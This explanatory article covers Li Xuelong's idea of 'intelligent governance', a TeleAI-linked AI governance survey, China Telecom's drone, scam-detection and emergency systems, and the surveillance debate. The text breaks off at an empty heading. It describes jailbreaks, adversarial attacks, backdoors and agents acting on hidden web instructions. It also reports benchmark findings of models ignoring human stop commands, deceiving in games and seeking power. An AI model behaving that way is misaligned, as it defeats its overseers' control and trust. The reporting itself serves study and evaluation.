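# Li Xuelong's "intelligent governance": making AI safe and using AI to govern

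## Who is Li Xuelong, and what does he mean by "intelligent governance"?

Li Xuelong (李学龙) is a Chinese computer scientist who works on artificial intelligence and computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images and video. He is chief technology officer of China Telecom, a big state-owned telephone and internet operator, and directs its Institute of Artificial Intelligence, TeleAI. "Intelligent governance" (智能治理, *zhineng zhili*) is the label for a view of AI governance attributed to him. It holds that people must make AI systems safe and controllable, and that they should also use AI to govern. This second part covers running cities, public safety, and what Chinese policy calls social governance (社会治理), the management of public order, services and disputes by the state together with other bodies.

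Li's "intelligent governance" covers two things that English usually names separately. "AI governance" in English mostly means the laws, standards and company rules that constrain AI, while a city's use of AI to direct traffic or monitor for floods usually comes under "smart cities" or "digital government".

No known talk, interview or article sets out the two sides of "intelligent governance", making AI safe and using AI to govern, in Li's own words. His exact phrasing is therefore uncertain, and it is not known when, on what occasion or to whom he presented the idea, or how he connects the two sides. Such a text may well exist in the archives of Xinhua, People's Daily, the China Computer Federation or the World AI Conference. For now, the evidence consists of related statements from his institute, his co-authors and his company's chairman.

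### Li and TeleAI

Li entered the University of Science and Technology of China in 1994 and later took a master's degree and a doctorate, according to *Xuelong Li*, a March 2026 copy of his Wikipedia article. He became chief technology officer in 2023 and director of TeleAI in 2024, according to the same article. The IEEE, the international engineers' association, made him a Fellow in its class of 2012 for contributions to pattern recognition and its use in processing multimedia signals. Academia Europaea elected him in 2017, and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence made him a Fellow in 2023. Li comes to governance as an engineer of machine perception, and this record includes no work in law or public administration. His other coinage, "Vicinagearth security" (临地安防), reflects the same background. It means using sensors and AI to protect the space near the ground,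 in the air, on land and under water.

TeleAI builds large models as well as studying them. It trained its TeleChat3 series entirely on Huawei's Ascend 910B chips, using Huawei's open-source MindSpore software, according to RCR Wireless' *China Telecom built its own AI models with home-grown hardware*. These are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some parts of the network for any given input. They also have a "thinking" mode, meant to leave a traceable record of the model's reasoning.

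Another project, AI Flow (智传网), spreads one AI service over a phone or sensor, a nearby server and a distant data centre. It relies on "familial models", which TeleAI (2025) described in a press release of 11 July 2025. These are models of several sizes that share a common stem and have compatible internal signals. The system stops processing an easy question early, after using only some of the parameters, and processes a harder one further. Because the models share intermediate results, the system saves computation when it switches between them. The design suits China Telecom, whose main asset is its network. The company's chairman, Ke Ruiwen, told its AI forum in Shanghai on 18 July 2026 that it has more than 900 data centres with a total power capacity of nearly eight gigawatts, according to a summary of his speech in 紫牛新闻's *中国电信柯瑞文：星辰共生 智惠伙伴* (2026). Ke added that AI Flow had just won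 the top award of that year's World AI Conference.

AI governance is one of the four research directions TeleAI lists. The others are AI Flow, intelligent optoelectronics (with an emphasis on embodied AI, meaning AI in robots and other physical machines) and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. The Chinese shorthand for the four is 一治三智, "one governance, three intelligences", because the Chinese names of the other three all begin with 智, the first character of "intelligence". Governance comes first in the list and takes up half the slogan, but that is weak evidence of priority. The release is about AI Flow and mentions governance only in the closing description of the institute, without defining it.

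### The two sides

Li signed a text that defines the first side, intelligent safety (智能安全). *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on AI governance, describes its subject as the "rules, practices, and technologies that guide the development and deployment of AI". The aim is AI that is ethically aligned, lawful and good for society throughout a system's life. The survey sorts the field into three layers, from inner to outer: the reliability of the model itself, the harms that arise in use, and questions of rights and accountability.

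Li is the last of more than sixty authors and one of two corresponding authors, who are responsible for the paper after publication. His authorship is good evidence that he endorses the framework, but weaker evidence that he wrote any particular sentence. The survey's definition covers governing AI but leaves out using AI to govern, which is the distinction that matters most here. From this text alone, a reader would take Li for a researcher on AI safety in a broad sense, with an unusually strong interest in attacks on models.

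That definition includes "technologies", and Jiang and colleagues treat defences against manipulated inputs, tests for invented facts and methods for inspecting a model's workings as governance, alongside law. They complain that developers now add governance as an afterthought when it should be a principle of design. Lawyers and political scientists tend to treat governance as a matter of institutions and technical safety as a separate field. Under the broader definition, it makes sense for an engineering institute to have a research programme in governance.

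The second side has no comparable definition. It is a list of fields of application (society, cities, public safety), and Vicinagearth security is the part Li has named and developed most fully.

China Telecom's nearest thing to a two-sided formula comes from Ke's Shanghai speech, which said the company holds to "AI for 安全" and "安全 for AI". The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both safety and security. The formula has the same structure as Li's idea, in that AI both serves a public good and is itself protected, but its scope is much narrower. According to 紫牛新闻, Ke was describing products and internal defences, including a large model that detects and deals with threats on the principle of setting AI against AI, and an agent built into programmers' tools that audits code for weaknesses before release. Both are cybersecurity tools rather than tools for governing a city.

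Elsewhere in the speech, Ke does mention government, but only as one of the industries, along with transport and manufacturing, to which the company supplies AI. The speech thus covers most of the elements of intelligent governance without joining them in a single framework. Ke does link using AI to securing it in one way, by saying that wherever the company's AI services extend, protection must extend at the same time. For a supplier, that is a commitment about products. It is unclear from Li's known texts whether he means the same by it or something larger about the conditions under which a state may rely on AI.

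### Governing intelligence, or governing intelligently

The English phrase "intelligent governance" conveys only half of the meaning of 智能治理. 智能 means "intelligence" or "intelligent", and writers often use it as a short form of 人工智能, artificial intelligence. 治理 means "to govern" or "governance". Chinese can join two such words without a preposition or ending to show how they relate. The first word can name what people govern, as in 环境治理 (environmental governance), or the means they use, as in 智能制造 (intelligent manufacturing). 智能治理 can therefore mean either governing AI or using AI to govern.

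A Chinese speaker can therefore mean both at once, but a translator has to choose. "Intelligent governance" suggests software for city halls and leaves out the work of keeping AI under control, while "governance of AI" leaves out the use of AI in government. The term 智能安全 is also ambiguous. In the account of Li's idea it means the safety of intelligent systems, but it could equally mean security by intelligent means, such as cameras that recognise faces.

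Chinese writers discuss both regulating AI and governing with it. *智能之治* (傅, 常 and 苏, 2026), a commentary on a Hunan news site, uses a near-identical phrase, roughly "the governance of intelligence", to mean regulating AI. It calls for a comprehensive AI law, risk management from design to retirement, and stricter supervision for riskier uses. The commentary has no connection with Li. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), published in the Communist Party theory journal 红旗文稿, the contributor Yang Jianlei discusses governing with AI, citing the current five-year plan on using it to raise the country's "governance capacity". Neither text combines the two senses under one name, as the idea attributed to Li does.

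治理 is also a more hands-on word than "governance". It means putting something in order, by engineering if necessary. Chinese speakers use it for cleaning up a polluted river or bringing a desert under control, where English speakers would say "treatment" or "remediation". In ordinary Chinese, one can 治理 both a model that produces false information and a congested junction, which makes the pairing somewhat less strange.

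### Safety, security and control

The second difficulty is *anquan* (安全), the Chinese word for both safety, the absence of accidental harm, and security, protection against people who mean harm. It is a safety failure if a medical model invents a dosage, and a security failure if a model follows instructions that an attacker hid in a document. Chinese readers tell from context which meaning is intended.

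Context often doesn't show whether *anquan* means "safety" or "security". The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, compares the *anquan* of AI with the older fields of 网络安全 ("cybersecurity") and 数据安全 ("data security") in its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026). A consistent translator would therefore write "AI security", but many would write "AI safety". CAICT stresses how far the new field departs from the older ones: the things that carry risk are more varied, defences are still exploratory, testing is harder and established management methods fit badly. A company's choice of partners and occasion may make the meaning clear. In September 2025 China Telecom, Huawei, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and others launched a paper during China's cybersecurity week, and its English title, as given in Shanghai Jiao Tong University's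 *First White Paper on AI Agent Security Governance* (2025), uses "security".

The meaning of *anquan* can also shift within one speech. Ke's passage on it begins with threats and code audits, where the word clearly means "security". It ends with the hope that AI will develop in a beneficial, *anquan* and fair direction, where the word must mean "safe".

Jiang and colleagues ran into the problem while writing in English. Their third layer, on rights, law and accountability, is titled "ethical security", which sounds odd in English. They explain that the security of social and institutional systems suffers when rights go unprotected or nobody answers for a harm, and that they do not mean "to equate ethics with conventional cybersecurity". The argument is easier to follow with 安全 (*anquan*) in mind, because the word is used for both national security (国家安全) and public safety (公共安全), and it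 readily covers threats to social order. The word also applies to both parts of Li's idea, because AI must have *anquan* and must help to provide it. These are different demands, since a camera network could resist every hacker and catch many criminals while its face recognition wrongly flagged innocent people.

"Controllable" (可控) also needs care because it has two meanings. In the official formula that AI should be "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控), it refers to human control over the technology. *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), a commentary carried in 法治日报, pairs the formula with Xi Jinping's call for timely measures against loss of control, a worry that Western AI safety researchers would recognise. But 可控 also appears in 自主可控, "independent and controllable", which refers to a supply of chips and software that no foreign government can cut off. Yang uses it this way in a 红旗文稿 essay,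 describing China's dependence on others for high-end training chips as a main bottleneck. Training TeleChat3 on Huawei hardware makes TeleAI's AI more controllable in the supply sense, but doesn't directly affect whether the model does what its operators want.

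## How would AI itself be made safe and controllable?

The fullest answer Li has co-authored is the survey of AI governance research that Jiang and colleagues first posted in August 2025 and have since revised for the journal *Science China Information Sciences*. The first version listed four corresponding authors, including Li, instead of two, and called the third layer "social ethics". The closing chapter changed most. In 2025 it consisted largely of ideas for new techniques, such as defences that simulate a contest between attacker and defender. The 2026 version gives much of that space to evidence, covering which tests a developer should run, who should sign off the results, and what should trigger retesting.

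### Three layers, from the model outward

"Intrinsic security" covers weaknesses in the model itself, before anyone adds filters or other outside protection. Jiang and colleagues include four topics here: deliberate attacks, robustness, hallucination and interpretability. Robustness means that a model keeps working when the light is poor, an object is half hidden or a speaker uses a dialect. They count as hallucination both false statements about the world and answers that depart from the user's own text or instructions. Interpretability is the effort to find out how a model reaches its output. One leading method, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a network's internal activity into simpler features that a person may be able to label. Auditors cannot yet rely much on its results, because the features can differ from one training run to the next and may track a coincidence instead of a cause.

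"Derivative security" concerns harms that arise from use, namely privacy leaks, bias and misuse. For example, an attacker can query a language model to work out whether a person's record was in its training data, and can sometimes extract training text word for word, including personal details. Larger models are more prone to this, according to Jiang and colleagues. Developers can delete duplicate texts before training, or add random noise during training so that no single record leaves a clear trace (differential privacy), though the noise lowers performance. They can also try to make a trained model "unlearn" a record, but this is hard to do without fully retraining it.

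The survey's discussion of misuse is mostly about deepfakes. Detection software checks for odd textures within a frame, anomalies in the frame's frequency pattern, or lips that don't match the sound. It often misses forgeries made with an unfamiliar technique.

"Ethical security" covers jobs and inequality, law, and who is responsible for a failure. Jiang and colleagues assign duties to designers, developers, users, auditors and regulators, and name a typical weakness for each. For instance, users rely on the system too much, and firms may influence the auditors who inspect them. The remedies include logs modelled on aircraft flight recorders and punishment for auditors who falsify reports. Jiang and colleagues also suggest compensation funds, based on workplace injury schemes, that would pay victims without a long search for fault.

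The paper describes this order as a move from a system-centred view to a societal one. The order also reflects who can act on each problem, which makes the scheme useful for dividing up work. A developer can retrain a fragile model, but a privacy leak also depends on whoever connects the model to a database, and retraining can't settle who should pay after an accident.

The layers overlap more than the scheme suggests. Jiang and colleagues discuss backdoors both as an attack on the model and as a privacy threat in deployment. A backdoor is a hidden trigger, planted during training, that makes a model misbehave when activated. Bias can also be present in a model long before anyone uses it. Opacity belongs to the innermost layer, but they give it as one of the main reasons accountability fails in the outermost. In the revised version, they say developers should assess all three layers at every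 stage of a system's life, so the layers are not steps to complete in order.

### Why defences against attack keep failing

An adversarial attack is an input designed to make a model go wrong. In the classic case, the attacker starts with an image x, whose correct label is y, and looks for a small change δ that makes an image classifier's error, L(f(x + δ), y), as large as possible while keeping the size of the change, ‖δ‖ₚ, below a limit ε. If ε is small enough, a person sees no difference between the two images.

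How the attacker finds δ depends on their access to the model. With full knowledge of the model (a "white-box" attack), the attacker can calculate which changes to the pixels raise the error fastest. Without it (a "black-box" attack), the attacker can send many queries and study the answers, or design the attack on a different model and hope that it also works on the target. Jiang and colleagues regard black-box attacks as closer to real conditions. For language models, the main threat is the "jailbreak", a piece of text worded so that the model's safety training fails to stop a harmful answer.

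They judge adversarial training to be the best defence for image models. The developer generates attacks during training and teaches the model to answer correctly despite them. Formally, the developer looks for the model settings that minimise the error under the worst permitted δ. With other defences, the developer tries to detect suspicious inputs or to "purify" them by removing the disturbance before the model processes them.

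Language models get their basic protection from training on human feedback. Developers then add safeguards that work while the model runs. Jiang and colleagues list filters that reject improbable strings of text, "circuit breakers" that interrupt the internal activity leading to harmful output, and systems in which several models check or rewrite an answer. For models that handle both pictures and text, software can test whether the picture and the text agree.

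The formula also shows why such defences fail on attacks they were not built for. Adversarial training protects against changes smaller than ε. A printed sticker changes only a small part of the picture, but by a large amount, so it falls outside the attacks on which the model trained. Similarly, a filter for improbable text can catch a string of gibberish but may miss a fluent jailbreak, which looks like ordinary prose. Jiang and colleagues add a case specific to inputs that mix images and text, in which a harmless picture and a harmless sentence lead to an unsafe result only when combined. In each case the defender had to specify in advance what an attack would look like. An attacker who knows the defence can design around it, and many published defences have proved weak against such "adaptive" attacks.

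Since no known defence closes this gap, much of what Jiang and colleagues ask of developers is testing and record-keeping. Before deployment, developers should write down who might attack the system and how, keep a register of risks, and plan their tests. To test resistance to attacks, the paper recommends adversarial questions written by people, systematic edits to ordinary test items, jailbreak attempts, and checks on whether a defence still works when conditions change. Developers should report accuracy on clean inputs alongside accuracy under attack, since a model that refuses everything would be safe but useless. Before release, there should be an audit report and a checklist that states the remaining risks and names the people who signed it off.

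During deployment, operators should monitor the system, keep logs and report incidents, while testers keep trying new attacks. Jiang and colleagues want the system retested after a model update, new data, fine-tuning, or a change in the standard prompts or user population. Their example is a language model that helps sort patients by urgency. Approval should require more than high average accuracy. The hospital would also need minimum accuracy for each group of patients, protection for their data, a rule for uncertain cases, a way to pass those cases to staff, and a clear division of responsibility.

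They also want developers to test for several risks together, because reducing one can worsen another. Training that protects privacy may reduce accuracy for some groups, and a model that admits uncertainty more often may become less useful. Someone then has to decide when the system should answer, refuse or hand over to a person. The need for that decision, which benchmark scores can't replace, is probably the survey's best argument for treating technical safety as part of governance.

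### Three failures and one diagnosis

Jiang and colleagues draw three main complaints from the literature: defences do not generalise to new threats, tests do not resemble real use, and rules differ between jurisdictions, which makes oversight inconsistent. They attribute all three to developers and institutions treating governance as an afterthought.

Their case on defences is strong, because defences in separate fields handle some changes in conditions but falter under others. Training image models on artificial blur and noise helps with the disturbances that developers simulated, but often not with others. Models that read heart signals can adapt to new hospitals and sensors but falter when conditions change severely. Deepfake detectors have the same weakness.

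*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a separate project, supports the same conclusion. It tested 22 language models from Chinese and American companies, first with direct requests and then with five kinds of jailbreak. The jailbreaks changed the models' safety ranking. Llama models looked robust under direct requests, but jailbreaks increased their rate of unsafe answers by anywhere from several times to orders of magnitude. For Claude models, the rate fell in some cases.

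That result also supports the complaint about tests. Jiang and colleagues base this complaint mainly on how researchers build benchmarks, fixing the questions and correct answers in advance while users, data and attackers keep changing. TruthfulQA, a well-known test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, has a fixed set of 817 questions. They also say that leading tests for bias reflect Western societies too heavily. They now describe a benchmark score as one item in a file of evidence, not as final proof of compliance.

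The evidence on fragmented rules is thinner. The survey summarizes regulations briefly and does not closely compare how different countries would treat the same system. The laws and official guidance in its bibliography are mostly European and American, including the EU's AI Act and California's privacy law. The first version still described the AI Act as a 2021 draft, a year after the EU had adopted it, but the revision corrected this. The survey proposes modular regulation, in which countries share principles such as human oversight and risk-based classification but adapt the details.

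The review does not show that governance comes too late. Jiang and colleagues argue that developers should stop treating safety as a late correction, but the only paper they cite for this is a 2019 benchmark that measures how well image classifiers perform on images with blur, noise and similar damage. It contains no evidence about how companies plan their products. Showing that governance is an afterthought would require evidence of when developers first considered safety, who had the power to delay a release, and whether earlier attention led to better results. Technical papers on attacks and defences rarely record this information.

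Adversarial training also doesn't fit the diagnosis well. Developers build it into the model from the start, as the authors recommend, and it still fails against unfamiliar attacks. Some of these problems may persist because they are hard, not because they were neglected. Earlier planning helps with neglect, but a hard problem may require keeping a system out of certain uses altogether.

Another reason for caution is that Jiang and colleagues do not explain how they chose the more than 300 references in what they call a systematic review, although they expected the number of papers on AI governance to pass 8,000 by the end of 2025. Some citations do not fit, such as a paper on measuring road roughness from a vehicle's vibrations and another on language models in academic peer review, both cited in the chapter on attacks. In the 2025 version they also wrote that GPT-4, acting as a judge, gave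 defendants with Hispanic names 20% longer sentences, but they cited no source for this claim. The survey is a useful overview of techniques, but readers should check individual claims against the original papers.

The call for earlier attention to safety is nonetheless common in China. CAICT describes AI adoption as a flywheel and writes that industry can develop sustainably only if the flywheel has a "safety core" (安全内核). CAICT thus shares the survey's view, but it adds no evidence about what developers do.

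### Does "controllable" include loss of control?

In the survey, control mostly means people and institutions controlling how a system is used. Developers set limits, auditors inspect, and human reviewers oversee critical decisions. In the revised version, Jiang and colleagues insist that automated compliance checks cannot replace bodies with the power to "approve, restrict, or halt deployment". This is a substantial idea of control, but it assumes that the system will not resist being stopped.

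The survey has no section on AI systems that resist shutdown, deceive their overseers or act on their own over long periods. It mentions agents and deceptive behaviour only in passing. For example, it notes that agents can expose personal data, and it lists autonomous weapons among misuses of AI. In most of the cases it discusses, the danger comes from an attacker, an error or a careless user. "Controllable" in this text therefore mainly means reliable, hard to misuse and subject to audit.

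The omission affects the paper's recommendations, which form a chain in which test results feed the audit report, the report shapes the deployment checklist, and the checklist sets the thresholds for monitoring. If a model behaved well under test and differently in use, the error would pass down the chain. Monitoring after release might catch it, but only if the operator had chosen to watch for the signs of trouble.

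Tong and colleagues, who work mainly at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, address these dangers directly in a framework of 94 risk categories. It has three tiers: basic safety, newer and more extreme risks, and risks in particular industries. The basic tier covers privacy, illegal use and false information, much as the survey does. It also covers "reward hacking", in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted, and "safe interruptibility", or whether people can stop a system mid-task. The middle tier includes manipulation, self-replication and loss of human control.

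Almost all the models did well on basic content and industrial safety but much worse on the newer risks. In tasks that required models to act as agents, Tong and colleagues observed "goal fixation", in which models kept pursuing a goal despite intervening commands from humans. Some models used deception in strategic games without being told to. Power-seeking behaviour also increased non-linearly as the models received more autonomy. The researchers' explanation is that developers have trained models thoroughly on familiar dangers, often by teaching them to avoid certain words and topics, but that this training does not carry over to long tasks. The survey's first criticism is similar, but the survey does not cover this area.

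These results come from constructed tests and do not measure how often a deployed system would ignore an order to stop. The ranking is also dated, because newer models have replaced many of those on the list. Tong and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3.2 with a version tuned for long reasoning, found the tuned version less safe on several measures, and suggested that the pursuit of extreme reasoning efficiency often inevitably weakens safety. One pair of models cannot support so general a claim. But the project does show that Chinese researchers can define loss of control as a separate risk and test for it. Tong and colleagues also cite an earlier report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory that assessed models for scheming, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research.

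The subject was not new, either. The 2025 survey's bibliography includes *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues that discusses reward hacking and the difficulty of supervising capable systems. These risks may have been left out to keep the survey manageable, or because harms that had already occurred took priority. The text does not make clear which, and it would be wrong to infer from the omission that Li dismisses the danger.

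China Telecom's work on agents fills part of the gap. Because an agent acts on its own, it may act on an error before a person has seen it. The company's joint white paper of September 2025 divides the risks by stage: perceiving the environment, planning and deciding, learning and remembering, and carrying out the task. This division helps because each stage needs a different check. For instance, an agent may take in hidden instructions from a web page at the perception stage, store them in memory and act on them days later, so a filter on its final answer would come too late.

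The white paper also contains 33 measures for organisations that design, deploy or run agents, along with cases from China Telecom and its partners. According to Shanghai Jiao Tong University, it defines who is responsible for which risks and sets "control boundaries" between the layers of a system and the parties involved. This comes closer than the survey to control over what an AI system does. However, the university's announcement does not list the measures, so it is unclear whether any deal with an agent that evades supervision rather than one that an outsider has hijacked. The announcement names Gu Dawu, a computer scientist at the university, as co-chief editor. It mentions neither Li nor TeleAI, and there is no good reason to credit Li with the measures.

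China Telecom has since taken the subject to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. In May, the company submitted *1st Revised text for XSTR.sem-AIA* (2026), a contribution on methods for evaluating the security of AI agents, for a meeting in June. Common methods would let buyers compare agents from different suppliers, which would partly address the survey's complaint about tests. Like the white paper, the contribution is credited to China Telecom, and the ITU listing names no individual author.

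## How is AI supposed to help govern cities and public safety?

Vicinagearth security is the nearest thing to a theory of AI for public safety in Li's own writing. One text that uses the term, *Water-related optics* (Li, 2024), reviews how light behaves in water and crosses between water and air. Li describes this research as a scientific basis for underwater security, which is one part of the Vicinagearth system. The review covers sensors, cameras, communication by light, and the software that interprets the signals. He expects the work to help with defence, production, safety and rescue in China's territorial waters.

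Vicinagearth, a journal that Li edits and Northwestern Polytechnical University pays for, covers the space from 1,000 metres below sea level to 10,000 metres above it, roughly where airliners cruise. By comparison, China's "low-altitude economy", the business of drones and other low-flying aircraft, generally stays below 1,000 metres, according to *基于低空智能网联体系的低空安全管控科学问题与展望* (Zhang Xuejun and colleagues, 2026). The applications listed in the journal's *Aims and scope* include traffic on several levels, disaster rescue, underwater monitoring of ports, ecological monitoring and fish farming at sea.

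These are mostly jobs for sensors and unmanned vehicles. They cover the public-safety part of "intelligent governance" well but hardly touch social governance in the Chinese policy sense, such as settling disputes or answering residents' complaints. *Vicinagearth Safety*, an editorial from Beihang University, is broader. It calls for social scientists and policy experts to work alongside engineers, and links the subject to national defence and social stability. Its English title uses "safety" where Li's abstract uses "security". The Chinese name, 临地安防, is closer to "security", because 安防 is the everyday word for the camera, alarm and entry-control trade.

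Li's institute, TeleAI, also does research on drones. A team of nine, with Li listed last, entered the drone-navigation track of *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026), a robotics competition. The track was "cross-modal", meaning it combined different kinds of data, such as text and images. Rescue or patrol drones could use this kind of navigation, but the team's work was a competition entry, not a deployed service.

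### How a phone network can watch the sky

Telephone companies have a role because their masts can detect objects as well as carry calls. *Integrated Sensing and Communication for Low-Altitude Security* (Ren, 2026) describes the method, which has no particular connection with Li. A mast sends a radio signal, and a drone reflects a little of it. If the echo returns after τ seconds, the drone is cτ/2 away, where c is the speed of light, so a delay of two millionths of a second means the drone is 300 metres away. The change in the echo's frequency shows how fast the drone is approaching or receding. Software can combine the readings from several masts into one track.

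Small, slow, low-flying objects are hard to track continuously over a wide area, and their pilots' intent is often unclear. Ren expects AI to help with both problems. Intent is much harder to check, because a hobbyist who has lost control may fly the same path as someone spying on a site.

At a Shanghai trade show in June 2024, China Telecom promoted a low-altitude network that combined 4G and 5G with cloud computing and satellites (Xu Zihao, *5G"下半场"开局 三大运营商各施高招*, 2024). In August 2025, about 100 days before China's National Games, the company's Guangdong branch announced a network to monitor airborne objects around the venues, using an advanced form of 5G and the BeiDou satellite navigation system (新花城, *High-Precision "Communication-Sensing-Computing" ensures "Low-Altitude Security" for venues*, 2025).

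Ke Ruiwen, China Telecom's chairman, gave the most recent figures in Guangzhou on 4 December 2026. The company's platforms for low-altitude security and supervision cover 45 cities, and its fire-warning system takes in 610,000 video feeds, according to IT168's *中国电信柯瑞文：智云筑基 智惠新程* (2026). Ke added that the company had set up a "digital and intelligent" line of air defence for November's APEC summit in Shenzhen. These are China Telecom's own figures, and they measure coverage, not how many drones or fires the systems detected or how often they raised false alarms.

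### Services, and who built them

Other products are closer to everyday administration. The "Public Services & Social Governance" section of *Operator Best Practices* (2025), a collection from the mobile operators' association GSMA, includes an environmental-governance model from China Telecom's Xingchen family, a Xingchen system that helps older people get around, and a system for questions about employment and social security. Ke also described a single portal where local governments and businesses can get computing power, models and applications.

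Figures for government hotlines and for the vision models that city managers use are harder to find. Ke said that AI handles 80% of calls on its own at China Telecom's own customer service line in Guangdong. That figure is a doubtful guide to government hotlines, because a complaint about a noisy building site needs an official with the power to act, while a question about a phone bill can usually be answered from a database.

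Other parts of China Telecom do some of this work. The company has a separate AI company, headed by He Zhongjiang according to MWC Shanghai's *Zhongjiang He*, and its provincial branches develop their own projects, some of which don't use a China Telecom model. In Jiangsu, where the local branch supports more than 100 drone projects, a court in Suzhou uses DeepSeek's R1 model to help judges read case files, according to *重构通信服务新维度 电信AI中屏助力居民智慧生活* (2025), a local newspaper feature. The feature praises the gain in accuracy but gives no figure.

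The most likely link to TeleAI is an emergency video system named after the institute's AI Flow project (智传网). The system sends video from disaster sites where the network is weak. Ke said it covers more than 500 districts and counties in all 31 provinces, and that rescuers used it after Typhoon Bavi and after a mudslide at the Gyirong border crossing in Tibet. He said the company developed the system itself, but he didn't name the team. Given the name, TeleAI's research probably went into it. Li also lists rescue as one of the purposes of Vicinagearth security.

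### What 80% accuracy means for a million calls

Liu Guiqing, a China Telecom executive, said at the AI for Good Summit in Switzerland on 9 July 2025 that the company could identify scam calls with over 80% accuracy and deepfake videos with over 90%, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Embracing AI for Good* (2025). Liu did not describe the test data or give a false-alarm rate, so readers can't judge how reliable the system's warnings are.

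Suppose a network carries a million calls, 1% of them are scams, and the detector correctly classifies 80% of scams and 80% of innocent calls.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam calls | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Innocent calls | 198,000 | 792,000 | 990,000 |
| All calls | 206,000 | 794,000 | 1,000,000 |

The detector catches most of the scams, yet only 8,000 of the 206,000 calls it flags are scams, or about 4%. Innocent calls are so much more common that the fifth of them it wrongly flags far outnumber the four fifths of scams it catches. In general, if p is the share of calls that are scams, s the share of scams the detector catches and t the share of innocent calls it lets pass, the share of flags that are correct is sp / (sp + (1 − t)(1 − p)). For half of the flags to be correct in this example, the detector would have to let about 99.2% of innocent calls pass.

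China Telecom's real system may do much better than this. If it examined only calls from numbers with unusual activity, and a fifth of those calls were scams, half of the same detector's flags would be correct. Liu was speaking Chinese and the transcript records an interpreter's English, so "accuracy" might also mean the share of flags that prove correct. In that case, only one flagged call in five would be innocent. If accuracy literally means the share of all calls judged correctly, it is a poor measure of scam detection, since a detector that never flagged anything would score 99% in the example.

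The harm from these errors depends on what happens after a flag. If the phone only shows a warning, 198,000 mistakes are a nuisance, although people may learn to ignore the warnings. If the operator automatically cuts off the number, a clinic or a delivery driver may lose a working day, and a police visit would be worse. Human review can prevent much of this harm, but at two minutes per call, reviewers would need almost 6,900 hours to check every flag. They would also have to listen to or read private conversations, 96% of them innocent. A stricter second test before review would reduce both the reviewers' hours and the number of innocent conversations they see. Anyone cut off by mistake would also need a quick way to get their number back.

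The same arithmetic applies to other rare events. If 1% of videos were deepfakes and a detector classified 90% of both real and fake videos correctly, only about one in twelve of the videos it flagged would be fake. If 610,000 cameras were looking for fires, even one false alarm per camera per month would add up to about 20,000 a day.

### The surveillance objection

Critics object that public safety tools also extend the state's power to watch people, who have little chance to contest the software's conclusions about them. China Telecom's own research shows how close the two uses can be. Before Li joined the company, Yu, Dong and Zhang (2021) built a patrol drone at its research institute, described in *Research on intelligent patrol application based on 5G networked unmanned aerial vehicle*. They adapted face recognition to video from low-flying drones and tested the system near a building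 site by checking whether people were wearing masks. A drone that can recognise faces could also be used to identify people, which a mask check doesn't require.

At a Beijing conference in 2025, companies and government researchers presented AI products to police officers from across the country, according to Wang's New York Times report, *China’s security state sells an AI dream*. A researcher from the Ministry of Public Security suggested that robots could patrol the streets and look out for things like protest banners. One chief executive proposed working out a person's habits and state of mind from their medical history, online shopping, dealings with neighbours and smart home appliances. Another company sells door locks that detect unauthorised occupants and electricity meters that flag unusual consumption.

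Sales talks are weak evidence of what the police use, and Wang found it hard to tell how many of the products worked. Procurement records are stronger evidence, and they show that the state-owned company SDIC Intelligence won a $2 million contract to help the city of Dongguan build profiles of mobile phone users from their movements, deliveries and contact lists. It also won a $200,000 contract to analyse people's locations and patterns of activity for a county in the southwest. Wang does not mention China Telecom, Li's employer, but any mobile operator must know roughly where its customers' phones are to connect their calls, so the question of who may use such data directly concerns the company.

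Surveillance may be dangerous even when it is inaccurate. Alison Sile Chen-Zhao, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, told Wang that it "doesn’t need to achieve a very high accuracy" to have its effect, because people who believe the state is watching them think twice before doing anything it might dislike. A system that raised 198,000 false alarms would be a poor scam detector but could still intimidate people. Wang describes no way for a tenant to find out about a flag or challenge it, though such a procedure would be unlikely to come up at a sales conference.

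Other research supports parts of the objection. *The Party's AI*, a report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, examines four areas where the Communist Party expanded its use of advanced AI fastest between 2023 and 2025. A summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *Chinese Surveillance and AI* (2025) adds that China is already the largest exporter of AI surveillance technology, so the effects may reach well beyond its borders. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, is more sceptical about how much control the state gains. He argues that AI can make the party less reliant on police officers, but that people will remain inventive and unpredictable, especially when official blunders cause them hardship.

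Semafor's *China using AI for censorship and surveillance* (2025) reports that, after a Politburo meeting on governing the internet, the China-watcher Bill Bishop noted that the authorities no longer treated AI merely as an industry to regulate. Like Li's idea, Bishop's observation concerns both making AI safe and using it to govern, but the analysts Semafor cites regard it as a warning.

### The replies made in China

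Many of the presenters in Beijing described benign uses, such as finding missing children and preventing identity fraud. A representative of iFlytek, a speech-recognition company, said its software could also check police officers for misconduct. Human rights groups accuse the company of helping the state monitor minorities, while iFlytek says it protects users' privacy and wants to preserve dialects and minority languages. Liu made a similar case for scam detection, arguing that defenders need AI because it has made fraud more believable. These benefits are real and justify particular uses, but the examples don't show what would stop an agency from using the same system for another purpose.

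China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, allows identification equipment in public places only where public security requires it and only with visible signs. It also gives people the right to refuse a decision that significantly affects their interests if it was made by automated means alone. Rules on facial recognition that took effect in June 2025 forbid organisations from making it the only way to verify identity where another method would work. These limits restrain shops, landlords and apps more than the police, because the law permits the cameras for public security, and state bodies need not notify people where doing so would impede their duties.

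This problem also exists outside China. Wang points out that civil rights advocates have criticised the New York Police Department for its widespread and often undisclosed use of tracking technology, but she calls the scale and sophistication of China's system unparalleled.

### Do the safeguards reach these systems?

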